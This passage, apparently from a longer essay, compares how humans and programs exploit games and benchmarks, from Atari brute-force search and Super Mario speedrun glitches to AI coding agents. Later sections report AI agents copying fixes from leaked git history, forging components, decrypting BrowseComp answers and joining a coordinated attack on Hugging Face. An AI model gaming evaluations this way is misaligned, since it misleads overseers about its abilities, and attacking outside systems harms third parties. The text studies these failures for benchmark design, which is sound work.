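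In the next game, the program usually takes the action with the highest value at each point, but has a small chance of taking a random one. Suppose its best game so far scored 500 points, and a random jump at the 200th action leads to 650. The backward pass carries the new total up to the root, and from then on the program normally repeats the first 199 actions and the jump. If the jump had led to 400 points, the program would have gone back to its old route. Random actions become less likely at points the program has visited often, which concentrates the search on the less explored later parts of the route.

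By replaying inputs, the Brute can return to any earlier point without relying on luck, much as it could with a savestate, though more slowly. A person could understand this method and keep the same records on paper. But the program chose an action every five frames, so a five-minute game could contain 3,600 actions, and a person would have to reproduce them almost perfectly to test a single change near the end.

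Machado and colleagues compared the Brute in five games with two methods that learn to choose actions from what is on the screen. DQN uses a deep neural network, while Sarsa(λ) is a simpler method with hand-designed visual features. Each program played for 50 million frames, or almost ten days of continuous play at normal speed, and the researchers averaged its scores from the last 100 games. The Brute scored 6,909 in *Asterix*, compared with 4,173 for Sarsa(λ) and 3,501 for DQN, and about twice as much as either in *Space Invaders*. It clearly lost in the other three games. In *Freeway* it averaged 1.1 points, compared with about 32 for the others, probably because rewards there are sparse and random changes seldom led to one.

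The 2015 paper had reported a stronger result, with the Brute beating the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. It used a different evaluation protocol, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, it was awkward that memorising inputs could work so well on a benchmark meant to test general competence.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a fix called sticky actions. At each step, the game may ignore the program's new choice and repeat the action it carried out last. If *a*(*t*) is the action the program chooses at step *t* and *A*(*t*) is the action the game carries out, then

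A(t) = a(t) with probability 1 − ς, and A(t) = A(t − 1) with probability ς.

With sticky actions and ς (sigma) set to 0.25, a change of action takes effect on the intended frame three times out of four, and otherwise arrives one or more frames late. A sequence of ten exactly timed changes succeeds about 5.6% of the time, and a sequence of 100 succeeds about once in three trillion tries. Sticky actions therefore give a program some of the unreliability of a human hand. A program that watches the screen can adjust after a late input, while one that follows a fixed list of inputs continues without adjusting.

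The table gives average scores without and with sticky actions.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

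The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while neither learning method lost more than a fifth in any game.

Researchers had already tried random starting positions, for example by making the program do nothing for a random number of steps at the start. Machado and colleagues write that programs like the Brute still did well under such rules, because nothing is random after the game starts. With 31 possible starts, the program can learn 31 routes. That takes more games, but each route is as reliable as before. In *Freeway*, waiting at the start has no effect.

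They also warn that random starts do not rule out bugs that need a perfectly timed sequence, and give Q\*bert as an example. Random starts made the million-point exploit in that game less reliable but still possible.

Savestates would undo much of the protection. A program that can save and reload during the scored run only has to retry each press until it registers, provided that each reload also draws fresh randomness. Ten exact presses, each with a 75% chance of success, would take about 13 tries in total. Go-Explore's first phase relied on restoring states in this way, and its input lists would have been fragile under sticky actions. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore used the lists as demonstrations to train networks to handle the noise. The networks beat average human scores in all 11 hard games they were trained on when tested with sticky actions.

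Sticky actions are now common but not universal. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the documentation for the current Atari software, recommends versions of the games that repeat the previous action 25% of the time. The older version that it calls the most popular does not use sticky actions. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) uses the 25% setting in 57 games, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends combining sticky actions with random waits at the start.

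By contrast, *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) switched sticky actions off to test models that play from images. The risk seems small there, because each run lasts 30 seconds and the model sees only the history of the current run. But an agent that could keep notes between runs would have only 300 actions per game to memorise.

### Systematic search since the Brute

Newer benchmarks still must guard against brute force. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Its developers ran random play for up to a million steps and required that it beat no level after the introductory one. If each step counts as one try, a million failures mean, with 95% confidence, that the chance of winning is below about three in a million per step.

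However, random play is a weak form of search because it repeats moves that have already failed. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested a program that, rather like the Brute, maps the states it has seen and the actions it has tried in each. With a limit of 4,000 interactions, the program solved 19 levels across six early games, while random play solved nine. On the three private games, a language-model agent solved five levels and random play solved six.

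Later, *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) found that strategies without intelligent exploration could reach solutions in all 25 of the benchmark's public games. These solutions earn less credit because the scoring penalizes extra actions, and a player who uses twice as many actions as a human gets a quarter of the credit. A benchmark that recorded only whether a level was solved would give brute-force solutions full credit.

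### People who automate and people who don't

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges on Crucible, a security training site where people practise attacking systems built on language models. Users could work by hand or write a script. Breaking the system was the intended task, so these were not exploits in the sense used here, but the effect of volume should be similar.

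About 2% of individual attempts worked, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The paper reports that 5.2% of users automated attempts, but that figure matches 347 of roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairs. The median user made 18 attempts, and the busiest made 37,698.

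The automated pairings averaged 472.5 attempts and the manual ones 8.0. The paper describes these as averages per session, but the totals only add up if they are per pairing. The automated pairings, about 5% of the total, therefore produced roughly three-quarters of all attempts. Automation took about 680 attempts per solved challenge, compared with 17 by hand. Its advantage came from volume, since each automated attempt was far less likely to succeed than a manual one. At the invented prices used earlier, $0.50 per manual attempt and $0.01 per automated one, a solution would cost about $8.40 by hand and $6.80 by script, excluding the cost of writing the script.

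The gap of 22 percentage points is hard to interpret because users chose their own methods. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve in a few minutes, so scripts were used disproportionately on harder challenges. That would make automation look worse than it is, and would help explain why successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6. But people who write scripts are probably also more skilled and more determined, which would make automation look better.

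When users are compared on the same challenge, which removes the difference in difficulty, automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. But some of those comparisons rest on one or two automated solutions, and they can't remove differences in skill.

The labels are uncertain too. Users did not report whether they had used a script, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it in stages. They first applied simple rules, such as counting any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier and used two language models to judge the likely cases. The judges often disagreed, with one marking 580 sessions as automated and the other 881. The final count was 868, which is lower than the second judge's total even though a session was supposed to count if either judge marked it. The researchers accept that they probably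 labelled some manual sessions as automated.

Because the study decides the label by the number of requests, it may count a very persistent person as automated and a script that succeeds on its fifth try as a person. It therefore partly compares people who made many attempts with people who made few. That is still good evidence that making more attempts helps, but weaker evidence that writing a script made the difference.

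### Many agents at once

A Crucible user with a script is still one person working on one challenge at a time, whereas an AI developer can start thousands of agents on the same set of tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July 2026 security evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents communicated with each other and about 700 took part in the attack.

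Agents that can communicate can divide the possibilities between them so that no two test the same one, and a single success is enough for all of them if they can share it. If 1,000 agents have separate tasks with the same weakness, and an exploit works once in 10,000 tries, they need about 10 million tries in total when each works alone. If the first to succeed can pass on a method that then works every time, they need about 11,000.

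Training also adds to the number of attempts. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a fast way to save and restore agents' working environments, explains that common training methods launch many attempts from the same starting state at every training step. Some also start new attempts from the middle of earlier ones, which saves progress as a savestate does. In a million attempts at a task, a training run would find a one-in-10,000 exploit about 100 times. Each success would earn a reward, so the model would probably find the exploit more often as training went on.

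## Reading a program's memory and files

An agent that can look up the answer doesn't need a million tries. The machine that runs a task usually holds much more information than it displays, including the positions of off-screen objects, the numbers that determine random events, and sometimes the solution itself. A person may know this information exists but have no practical way to read it during play, while a program running on the same machine can often read it with little effort.

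### What the screen leaves out

*Super Mario Bros.* (1985), for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), is a well-documented example. The console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. With so little room, programmers usually stored each important fact about a game at its own fixed address. Data Crystal's *Super Mario Bros./RAM map*, a guide on a community website, lists the number of lives at address 0x075A (in base 16) and the world at 0x075F. It also lists many values that never appear on the screen, including a counter that makes the game check only once every 21 frames whether a level is over.

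The screen can also differ from the memory. The game keeps the coin total in one byte and the digits it displays in two others. A well-known trick leads to a level displayed as World -1. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) explains that this is really World 36-1. The game has no symbol for 36, so the space before the dash looks empty.

A reader of the memory also has to know what each byte means, which is easy to get wrong. Murphy gives 0x757 as the address for lives and 0x760 for the level. *SuperMarioBros Disassembly*, doppelganger and McFadden's annotated listing of the game's code, places lives at 0x75A and a flag for the game timer at 0x757. It places the level number that players see at 0x75C and an internal number for finding areas at 0x760.

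On an ordinary console, a player can't see any of these bytes. Emulators can display them, and speedrunners use memory viewers to read them, but the values can change every frame. At one second per byte, a person would need 34 minutes to read the memory of a single frame, which a program can copy almost instantly. Someone who already knows which three or four bytes matter can watch just those, so most of the human effort goes into finding them.

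### Inferring a goal from bytes that rise

Murphy wrote two programs, learnfun and playfun, that play NES games using only the contents of memory, without the picture or the sound. The programs are real, although the paper appeared at a conference for joke research.

Learnfun starts from a recording of a person playing. For *Super Mario Bros.*, the recording was about 4,000 frames long, or just over a minute. The program looks for bytes that tend to rise, on the assumption that winning means making some number go up, such as the score or Mario's position.

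One byte is often not enough. World 2-1 comes after World 1-4, so the level number falls from 4 to 1 even though the player has advanced. Adding the world and level numbers doesn't help, since the sum falls from 5 to 3. Murphy instead uses lexicographic order, which works like alphabetical order. It compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal. For a world *w* and a level *l*,

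(w₁, l₁) < (w₂, l₂) if w₁ < w₂, or if w₁ = w₂ and l₁ < l₂.

World 1-4 comes before World 2-1 because 1 is less than 2, so the levels don't need to be compared. The game stores both numbers counting from zero, as (0, 3) and (1, 0), which doesn't change the order. For a longer list of bytes, the order depends on the first byte that differs.

Learnfun has to find such a list without knowing what any byte means. Suppose a recording has only four moments, and three bytes change:

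| Moment | Byte A | Byte B | Byte C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A byte can go first on the list only if it never falls from one moment to the next and rises at least once. A falls right away and C falls at the end, so B goes first. The first three moments have the same value of B, so only they still need comparing. Across those, C rises once and never falls, while A drops from 9 to 0, so C goes second. Only moments 2 and 3 are still tied, and A rises between them, so A goes third. A person might recognise B, C and A as the world, the level and the screen within the level, but the program can find this order without knowing what the bytes represent.

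In a real recording, several bytes may qualify at each step. Learnfun picks one at random and repeats the process to make many lists, some from the full recording and some from parts of it. It gives more weight to lists whose values end much higher than they started. Because the program finds the bytes itself, the wrong addresses in Murphy's paper had no effect on how it played.

### Choosing the next ten frames

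Playfun searches for inputs that make these lists go up. The NES controller has eight buttons, so there are 256 possible inputs per frame and about 10^24 possible sequences of ten frames. Murphy narrowed the search by cutting the person's recorded inputs into ten-frame pieces, such as holding right while jumping, and the program builds most of its plans from those pieces.

The program keeps 40 plans, each 50 to 800 frames long. In every round, the first ten frames of each plan become a candidate for the next move. The program restores the current state of the game, plays one candidate, and then tries all 40 plans from that point, comparing the memory at the end of each with the memory at the start. After testing every candidate, it commits to the one with the best prospects and replaces the worst plans. Occasionally, it also goes back to try to improve a stretch it has already played.

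Each round therefore involves 1,600 trial runs. If the plans average 425 frames, the middle of the allowed range, the program simulates about 680,000 frames to choose the next ten. At half a millisecond per frame, that takes 340 seconds of processor time, or about 28 seconds if twelve processes share the work. This estimate ignores the time saved by reusing earlier results, but it roughly matches Murphy's report that a high-end desktop computer took about an hour to produce 1,000 frames, or less than 17 seconds, of finished play. A person trying the same plans by hand at normal speed would need more than three hours to choose the next sixth of a second of play.

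A large search helps little when the goal is wrong. In one run, the program used about 1,000 hours of processor time and kept getting stuck in the second level, where Mario climbed onto a ledge for some coins and stayed there until time ran out. Murphy then found a mistake in how learnfun weighted its lists. After he fixed it, Mario collected the coins, jumped back down and finished the level on the first try.

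### Bugs and the pause button

The search also found bugs in the games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, touching an enemy while moving downwards counts as stomping on it, even if the enemy is above Mario. In one run, Mario bounced off an enemy towards the feet of another and started to fall just before they touched. The game counted this as a stomp, and the extra bounce carried him onto a platform he couldn't otherwise have reached.

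A person could understand this trick and probably do it with practice, so the barrier is mostly effort. The player has to reach the top of the jump just before the second enemy arrives, and without savestates a mistake can mean losing a life and replaying part of the level.

The program also used the pause button in odd ways. In *Bubble Bobble*, it paused for about 1,000 frames when all its plans looked bad, tried new random plans until it found a good one, then resumed and killed three monsters. In *Tetris*, it never completed a line, but it paused the game just before losing and left it paused. Murphy suggests that pausing in *Bubble Bobble* probably registered as modest progress because some bytes, such as the position in the music, kept rising. If so, the program was raising its own measure of success without advancing in the game, which is an early example of reward hacking.

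Anyone can press pause, so a person could do the same with little effort. But leaving the game paused forever doesn't help someone who wants to win. The exploit helped only an actor whose reward came from the wrong numbers.

Even though it could read memory, the program played some games badly. In *Pac-Man*, it died on the first level with 13 dots left that none of its plans had reached. It also did badly at *The Karate Kid*. The main goal there is to lower the opponent's health, but learnfun could only look for bytes that go up.

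### Fixes in a project's history

Language-model agents can sometimes read memory too. METR found that OpenAI's o3 had read a precomputed answer during a test. But many of the known cases involve ordinary files. Coding agents usually work in a container, a sealed-off copy of a project with the software needed to run it. The agent receives a written problem, much as a player sees a screen, but it can also search the container's files. These may include tests and the project's version history, which records every saved change, or commit.

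SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, has 731 public tasks. Its makers restored real software projects to their state before a known fix. In 2026, the AI company Poolside noticed that a model it was training had gained about 20 percentage points on the benchmark over a weekend, reaching around 64%. This score would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump. Adams, Patankar and Martin explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the containers still held the projects' later history, including the fixes.

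In the example they published, the agent searched the history for a function's name, looked at a summary of the most relevant commit, and then displayed the full change. Between the first and third commands, the token count (a measure of how much text a model has processed) rose less than 2%, from 53,600 to 54,500. Adams and colleagues don't give a corrected score, so part of the jump may have come from other shortcuts or from real improvement.

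A human tester who knows the version-control program git could type the same three commands in a minute or two, for about $1 at $30 an hour. The human and the model can therefore both execute the exploit, and it usually costs much less than an honest fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* classifies only 196 of the 500 tasks in a related benchmark as taking less than 15 minutes to fix. A competent tester who didn't use the git history probably either didn't think of it or considered it cheating.

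Human reviewers had already missed this kind of leak. In 2024, OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified by having 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people reviewing each one. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the screening was meant to remove tasks with problems such as unclear instructions or tests that rejected correct fixes. In 2025, SWE-bench containers were publicly reported to expose later commits. A reviewer could have found the leak with one command, but reviewers checking whether a task was fair had little reason to search for its answer.

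The leak also matters during training. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model in containers that still had the later commits. The researchers counted the model's commands that search the full history and found that it tended to earn its rewards by running them.

### Looking up answers that the agent could work out

Deleting the later history removes only one source of answers. Adams and colleagues found that agents then tried to copy the project from GitHub, the website that hosts it, or looked for other versions in package registries and web archives. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that an agent downloaded the published version of the exact test file it needed. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable to some degree, through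 leaked history or web searches.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how often this happens. An automated auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro and found that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. With the history sealed and internet access restricted, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, made by Jain's company, Cursor, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, about as much as Poolside's jumped.

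Opus 4.8 apparently looked up many fixes that it could have worked out. The 63% amounts to about 400 tasks, but the model solved only about 100 fewer without access to the answers. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A leading model copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks, and it still solved 237 of them when the researchers blocked GitHub. An agent may therefore use an exploit simply because it is easier, even when it can do the task honestly.

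Some models do this more than others. In Jain's tests, the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the stricter rules, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. Models also tried to cheat more often when instructed to keep working without stopping. Adams and colleagues told their agent not to copy solutions, which reduced copying but didn't eliminate it. Since the files were equally easy to read in each case, these differences seem to come from the models' willingness to cheat more than their ability.

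It can be unclear whether using outside material is cheating. On one Terminal-Bench task, an agent found a short graphics program on its author's website and used it as inspiration without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues are reluctant to call this cheating, because finding solved problems that resemble a new one is an important part of programming. A human tester with a browser might well do the same and see nothing wrong with it.

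An agent that can read files can often change them too. Dan and colleagues found that agents sometimes forged a software component that they could not download. The forgeries passed when the scoring program ran in the agent's own container, but failed in a clean copy. The new version of the benchmark therefore scores every solution in a clean copy. It also removes the later history and lets the agent's container connect only to the model.

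Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on that revision, doing a different job from the agents: they reviewed suspected defects. Whenever they changed a task's instructions, another engineer who had not seen the original task or its fix had to solve it from the new text alone. The original fixes are public, so this check presumably relied on the second engineer's honesty in not looking them up.

### The protected answers in BrowseComp

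BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, though encrypted copies of them are available online. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that on two questions, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. On one of them, it first used about 30 million tokens on ordinary searches in twelve languages. It confirmed one decrypted answer with a normal web search and submitted the other without checking it. It tried the same strategy on 16 other tasks but failed for technical reasons.

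The effect on the benchmark score was small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists a correction for a version of the test in which several agents worked together. Anthropic found 11 "unintended solutions", blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a change of about a quarter of a point, compared with 20 points in Poolside's case. Effort may explain much of the difference, since three short commands were enough to find a fix in a project's history, while the BrowseComp answers took a long chain of steps that the model began only after hundreds of failed searches.

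A human tester could also have recovered the answers, and would have had a head start. A hired tester knows that they are working on a test and may well know which one, while the model had to infer that it was taking a test and then find out which. A programmer who knew the benchmark's name could probably recover all 1,266 answers in an hour or two, for $30 to $60.

Searching for the answers honestly costs far more than using the exploit, so a programmer considering cost alone should have chosen the exploit. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) required human searchers to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and they solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. At two hours each, the full set would take about 2,500 hours, or $76,000 in wages.

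That study's rules allowed only web search, whereas Anthropic's agents could also run code. A searcher who followed the rules might have found the encrypted answers but would have had no practical way to read them. Only the study's rules made this an exploit that a person could see but not execute. If the same person had a programming tool, the main thing stopping them would be a sense that decrypting the answers was improper. Whether it seemed improper would depend on the instructions. Nobody had restricted how the model could search, so Anthropic did not classify its behavior as a security problem.

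Time limits can have a similar effect. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), four native Korean speakers had 30 minutes for each of 60 questions about Korean topics, and 44 of the attempts ended without an answer. GPT-5.5 answered 26 of the same questions correctly. The paper warns that these results do not show what people could do with unlimited time or specialised tools. The results also can't show whether people could have recovered a hidden answer key, since half an hour is probably too short to find one and write a program to decode it, even for a tester willing to cheat.

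## Tool-assisted speedruns and arbitrary code execution

Half an hour is little time to find a hidden route to an answer, but players of old console games have had decades to look for shortcuts, and they have kept unusually good records of what they found and who could perform it. Speedrunners try to finish a game as fast as possible, and many use any bug that helps. Some play in real time with a controller. Others make tool-assisted speedruns, choosing each input on an emulator and then playing back the whole list. A tool-assisted run can show an exploit working years before anyone manages it by hand, so speedrunning is probably the longest record of exploits that people understood before they could perform them.

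Tool-assisted speedruns go back to the shooter *Doom*. A modified version let players record a run in slow motion and over several sessions, and in June 1999 three players opened a website for the results. In 2003, a video of a Japanese player called Morimoto finishing *Super Mario Bros. 3* in 11 minutes spread online without being clearly labeled as tool-assisted. Few viewers had heard of tool-assisted play, and many called it cheating.

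### What each tool removes

Frame advance, which stops the game after every frame, removes the timing limit. Savestates let the player retry without losing much progress, and memory viewers show the game's hidden state. Scripts remove the tedium by trying hundreds of small variations while the player does something else.

Together, the tools also let players control luck. A game's random numbers often depend on what the player has just done, so makers of tool-assisted runs routinely reload and press a button one frame later to try for a different item from the same enemy.

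The finished run is a small file, which Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter describe in *Pokémon Plays Twitch* as a list of every button press sent to the console, frame by frame, from the time it is switched on. Anyone with the same game and emulator can play the list back and check the result. A replay device plugged into the controller ports can also send the list to a real console, which shows that the run doesn't depend on a fault in the emulator. The best-known replay device is TASBot, a circuit board that Cecil attached to a toy robot.

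Someone still has to find the bug and work out why it happens, which can take much longer than making the run. Human speedrunners also practise with these tools, so their records partly depend on them too. Motherboard's *The 33 Year Quest for the Perfect Run of Super Mario Bros* describes runners reloading a savestate to practise one glitch repeatedly, which they can't do in the attempt that counts.

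### Why the rankings are separate

Communities rank tool-assisted and real-time runs separately because they measure different things. A tool-assisted record is the fastest finish anyone has shown to be possible, and a real-time record is the fastest a person has managed in one sitting. A joint ranking would mostly reward patience with an emulator, and would give people a reason to pass off edited recordings as live play.

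Timing for tool-assisted speedruns starts when the console powers on, while timing for real-time runs of *Super Mario Bros.* starts when the player gains control of Mario. The same tool-assisted run of the game takes 4:57.54 by the first method and 4:54.265 by the second.

Some tool-assisted runs follow the rules for human players to find out how fast a person could ever be. An ordinary NES controller can't register left and right at the same time, and real-time rules ban the combination. The fastest tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.* uses this combination and finishes in 4:54.032. A tool-assisted run without it finishes in 4:54.265, which is the better estimate of the human limit.

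Players also sort runs into categories that allow different exploits, so the same run can be a record in one category and break the rules of another. TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario World* lists a run of 41.68 seconds that uses a glitch to end the game, one of just under ten minutes that uses the game's own warps, and one of about an hour and a quarter that finds all 96 exits. When Hackaday reported on a human player who had jumped straight to the credits, some readers complained that he hadn't beaten the game, while others replied that reaching the credits was the stated goal of that category. The game's designers would presumably agree with the complaints.

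### How positions become instructions

The glitch that ends *Super Mario World*, a 1990 game for the Super Nintendo (SNES), is an example of arbitrary code execution (ACE). In ACE, the player puts instructions in a running program's memory and makes the program carry them out.

A processor works through a list of numbers, in which each number or short group of numbers stands for a simple operation, such as loading or storing a value. TASVideos explains that a pointer marks the current place in the list. Normally, the pointer moves through the game's program, which is stored on the cartridge in memory the player can't change. Information that changes during play, such as each enemy's position, is stored as numbers in a separate working memory, and nothing marks those numbers as data rather than instructions. If a bug sends the pointer into the working memory, the processor runs the numbers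 there as instructions. This usually crashes the game, but a player who has arranged the numbers beforehand can choose what happens.

The notes in *Submission #10588* (IgorOliveira66X, 2026) include a piece of *Super Mario World* code that is six numbers long. The table lists the numbers in decimal, as if they were the horizontal positions of six objects in a level.

| Number | As a position | As an instruction |
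|---|---|---|
| 169 | Object 1 is at 169 | Load the next number |
| 24 | Object 2 is at 24 | The number to load |
| 141 | Object 3 is at 141 | Store it at the address given next |
| 25 and 0 | Objects 4 and 5 are at 25 and 0 | The address, which is 25 |
| 107 | Object 6 is at 107 | Go back to what the game was doing |

Memory address 25 holds the number for Mario's current power-up. A player who put six objects in the right places and order, then sent the pointer to the first one, would change Mario's power-up without touching an item.

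The credits warp uses the same idea to finish the game. Hackaday describes the version that people perform:

1. The player moves objects to exact places, so that their positions spell out a short program.
2. Yoshi, the dinosaur that Mario rides, starts to eat a coin. Mario jumps off and collects the coin at the same moment. The game still has a record of something in Yoshi's mouth, but the record now points to an empty slot.
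3. An enemy called Chargin' Chuck appears and takes over the empty slot. The game now treats Yoshi as having eaten the Chuck, which is normally impossible.
4. The game's data happen to label the Chuck as a power-up, so the game looks up the effect of eating one. The programmers never wrote an effect, and the pointer ends up in a part of memory with no proper instructions.
5. From there, the pointer reaches the list of positions, and the processor runs the player's program.

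According to freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015), the program changes the game's mode number from 20 (normal play in a level) to 28 (partway through the credits).

A person watching the screen can follow the first three steps but could not guess the last two. *Submission #6432* (Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun, 2019) traces what happens after the Chuck in a tool-assisted version. The pointer arrives at an address with no memory behind it, so the processor repeatedly runs the last value left on its data lines. It runs a long series of junk instructions and reaches the player's code only because one of them happens to disable the interrupts that would have sent it back. The notes call this "a miracle". The exploit is easy to describe now because people with memory viewers and a good knowledge of the processor have already worked out how it runs.

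### Masterjun's run and its 7,536 re-recordings

*Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) is a run of *Super Mario World* that TASBot performed on a real console at a charity event in January 2014. It lasts 8,726 frames, or about two minutes and 25 seconds. Roughly the first 100 seconds set up a glitch, and the rest uses it to build playable versions of *Snake* and *Pong* inside the game.

In this run, the objects' positions only redirect the pointer to where the console stores controller readings. From then on, the console executes button presses as instructions. Each controller supplies two bytes. TASBot imitated eight controllers and changed their buttons three times per frame, which gave 48 bytes of new code per frame. To match this, a person would need to set 128 buttons correctly about 180 times a second.

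Masterjun reloaded a savestate 7,536 times while making the run, about once for every 1.2 frames of the finished version. IgorOliveira66X's July 2026 run has 74,172 re-recordings and lasts 585,726 frames, or two hours and 42 minutes. It changes the game's graphics, text and music while Mario plays through it. For comparison, the table also includes the 2019 run by Doomsday31415 and colleagues; *Submission #7252* (Repressed, 2021), a first attempt at a credits warp; and *Submission #10211* (HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues, 2026), a run of *The Lost Levels*, the Japanese sequel to *Super Mario Bros.*

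| Run | Length | Re-recordings | Re-recordings per second of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masterjun, 2014 | 2:25 | 7,536 | 52 |
| Doomsday31415 and colleagues, 2019 | 0:42 | 23,139 | 555 |
| Repressed, 2021 | 1:49 | 1,451 | 13 |
| HappyLee and colleagues, February 2026 | 7:45 | 70,432 | 152 |
| IgorOliveira66X, July 2026 | 2:42:26 | 74,172 | 8 |

The July 2026 run is 67 times as long as Masterjun's but took only about ten times as many re-recordings. The number of re-recordings seems to depend mostly on how much the makers cared about speed. IgorOliveira66X wanted to entertain and didn't plan a route, while the 2019 team was trying to beat an already fast run and saved eight frames, or 0.13 seconds. Repressed admits that the 2021 run could have been faster.

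The reload count is a poor measure of working hours, because it leaves out research and can include reloads made by a script. But it does show roughly how long the same work would have taken without savestates. If the 7,536 reloads had been spread evenly over Masterjun's run, and each had meant replaying everything from the start, the replays alone would have taken about 150 hours. On the same assumptions, the replays for the July 2026 run would have taken more than 11 years.

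IgorOliveira66X also used ChatGPT to write code, search for the game's routines and find memory addresses, and calls it a tool like savestates or frame advance. If so, it removes the limit set by expertise. In the notes, IgorOliveira66X claims that they could have done the same work alone in hours or days. But they also report that ChatGPT wrote all the code for adding new music and that they don't fully understand that part, which suggests that ChatGPT did more than save time, at least for the music.

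### The credits warp by hand

Dot Esports (2015) reports that a streamer called Jeffw356 used the credits warp glitch on an emulator in July 2014, six months after Masterjun's demonstration. In January 2015, SethBling, a programmer and speedrunner, became the first person to do it on a real SNES. The run took 5:59.6, which was slower than the emulator run, but it showed that the trick worked on the original hardware. Most accounts date the first human credits warp to this console run.

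SethBling could not use an emulator's tools during the run, but according to a reader's comment under Hackaday's article, he prepared by writing an emulator script that showed exactly where to put each object and then memorising the positions. Another comment gives a time of 4:49 from the next day. An update to freek.dev's post reports that a player called Carlsagan42 had got below two minutes.

In March 2016, SethBling entered a much longer program by hand, a version of the phone game *Flappy Bird*. Kill Screen's *The hacker pulling off SNES glitches that only machines were supposed to* explains that he had to stand Mario at 331 exact positions, one for each byte of code. Popular Science's *Super Mario and Flappy Bird Hacked Together Into One Game* compares this to typing by moving a cursor along a line of letters and clicking each one.

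Sources disagree on how long the YouTuber took to create Flappy Bird by hand in Super Mario World. Digital Trends' *Super Mario World exploit transforms game into Flappy Bird* gives almost an hour, while CGMagazine's *YouTuber Manually Creates Flappy Bird in Super Mario World* gives about an hour and a half for the live broadcast and an hour for a flawless attempt. The shorter figure may cover only the entry of the code. If he entered the 331 bytes in an hour, he averaged one about every 11 seconds. At its full speed of 48 bytes per frame, TASBot would enter them all in seven frames, or about an eighth of a second.

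A mistake could crash the game or force him to redo a section. If he had entered each byte correctly 99% of the time, and every error had ended the attempt, he would have finished only about 3.6% of his attempts. At 99.9%, he would have finished about 72%. He could get close to the higher figure because the task depended far more on position than on timing. He had made the coin counter display Mario's coordinates, so he could check each position against his notes before continuing. The preparation took months, and another hacker, p4plus2, wrote the code.

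The next large improvement came from a simpler setup. Game Informer's *Speedrunner Beats Super Mario World Within A Minute* (2018) reports that SethBling finished the game in 54.56 seconds on a Tuesday (30 January). The previous record was 1:13.32. Kotaku Australia's *People Can Now Beat Super Mario World In Less Than A Minute* describes how he plugged in four controllers and left certain buttons on them pressed down. Like Masterjun, he used buttons as code, but his could stay as they were while he played, so two hands were enough.

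By June 2020, the record was 41.022 seconds, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Super Mario World (0 Exit)*. The holder, FURiOUS, had been training since 2014 and found it hardest to put Yoshi in the right spot to spit out the shells. The time is slightly lower than the 41.68 seconds of the 2019 tool-assisted run, but the human player probably wasn't faster, because the tool-assisted clock starts at power-on and the human clock presumably started later.

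The human time fell by a factor of almost nine in about five and a half years. Shorter runs also made practice faster, since a failed attempt wastes at most 41 seconds in the 2020 version, compared with up to six minutes in the 2015 version.

### Tricks that people learned and one they haven't

The flagpole glitch in *Super Mario Bros.* lets players skip the usual wait for the flag to come down when Mario touches the flagpole at the end of a level. Tool-assisted runs used it for years while players thought it was impossible to perform in real time. In September 2016, a glitch hunter known as sockfolder found a setup that worked consistently, and a month later a player called Kosmic set a world record with it. By 2018, when Motherboard reported on the glitch, top players were using it on two levels in a single run.

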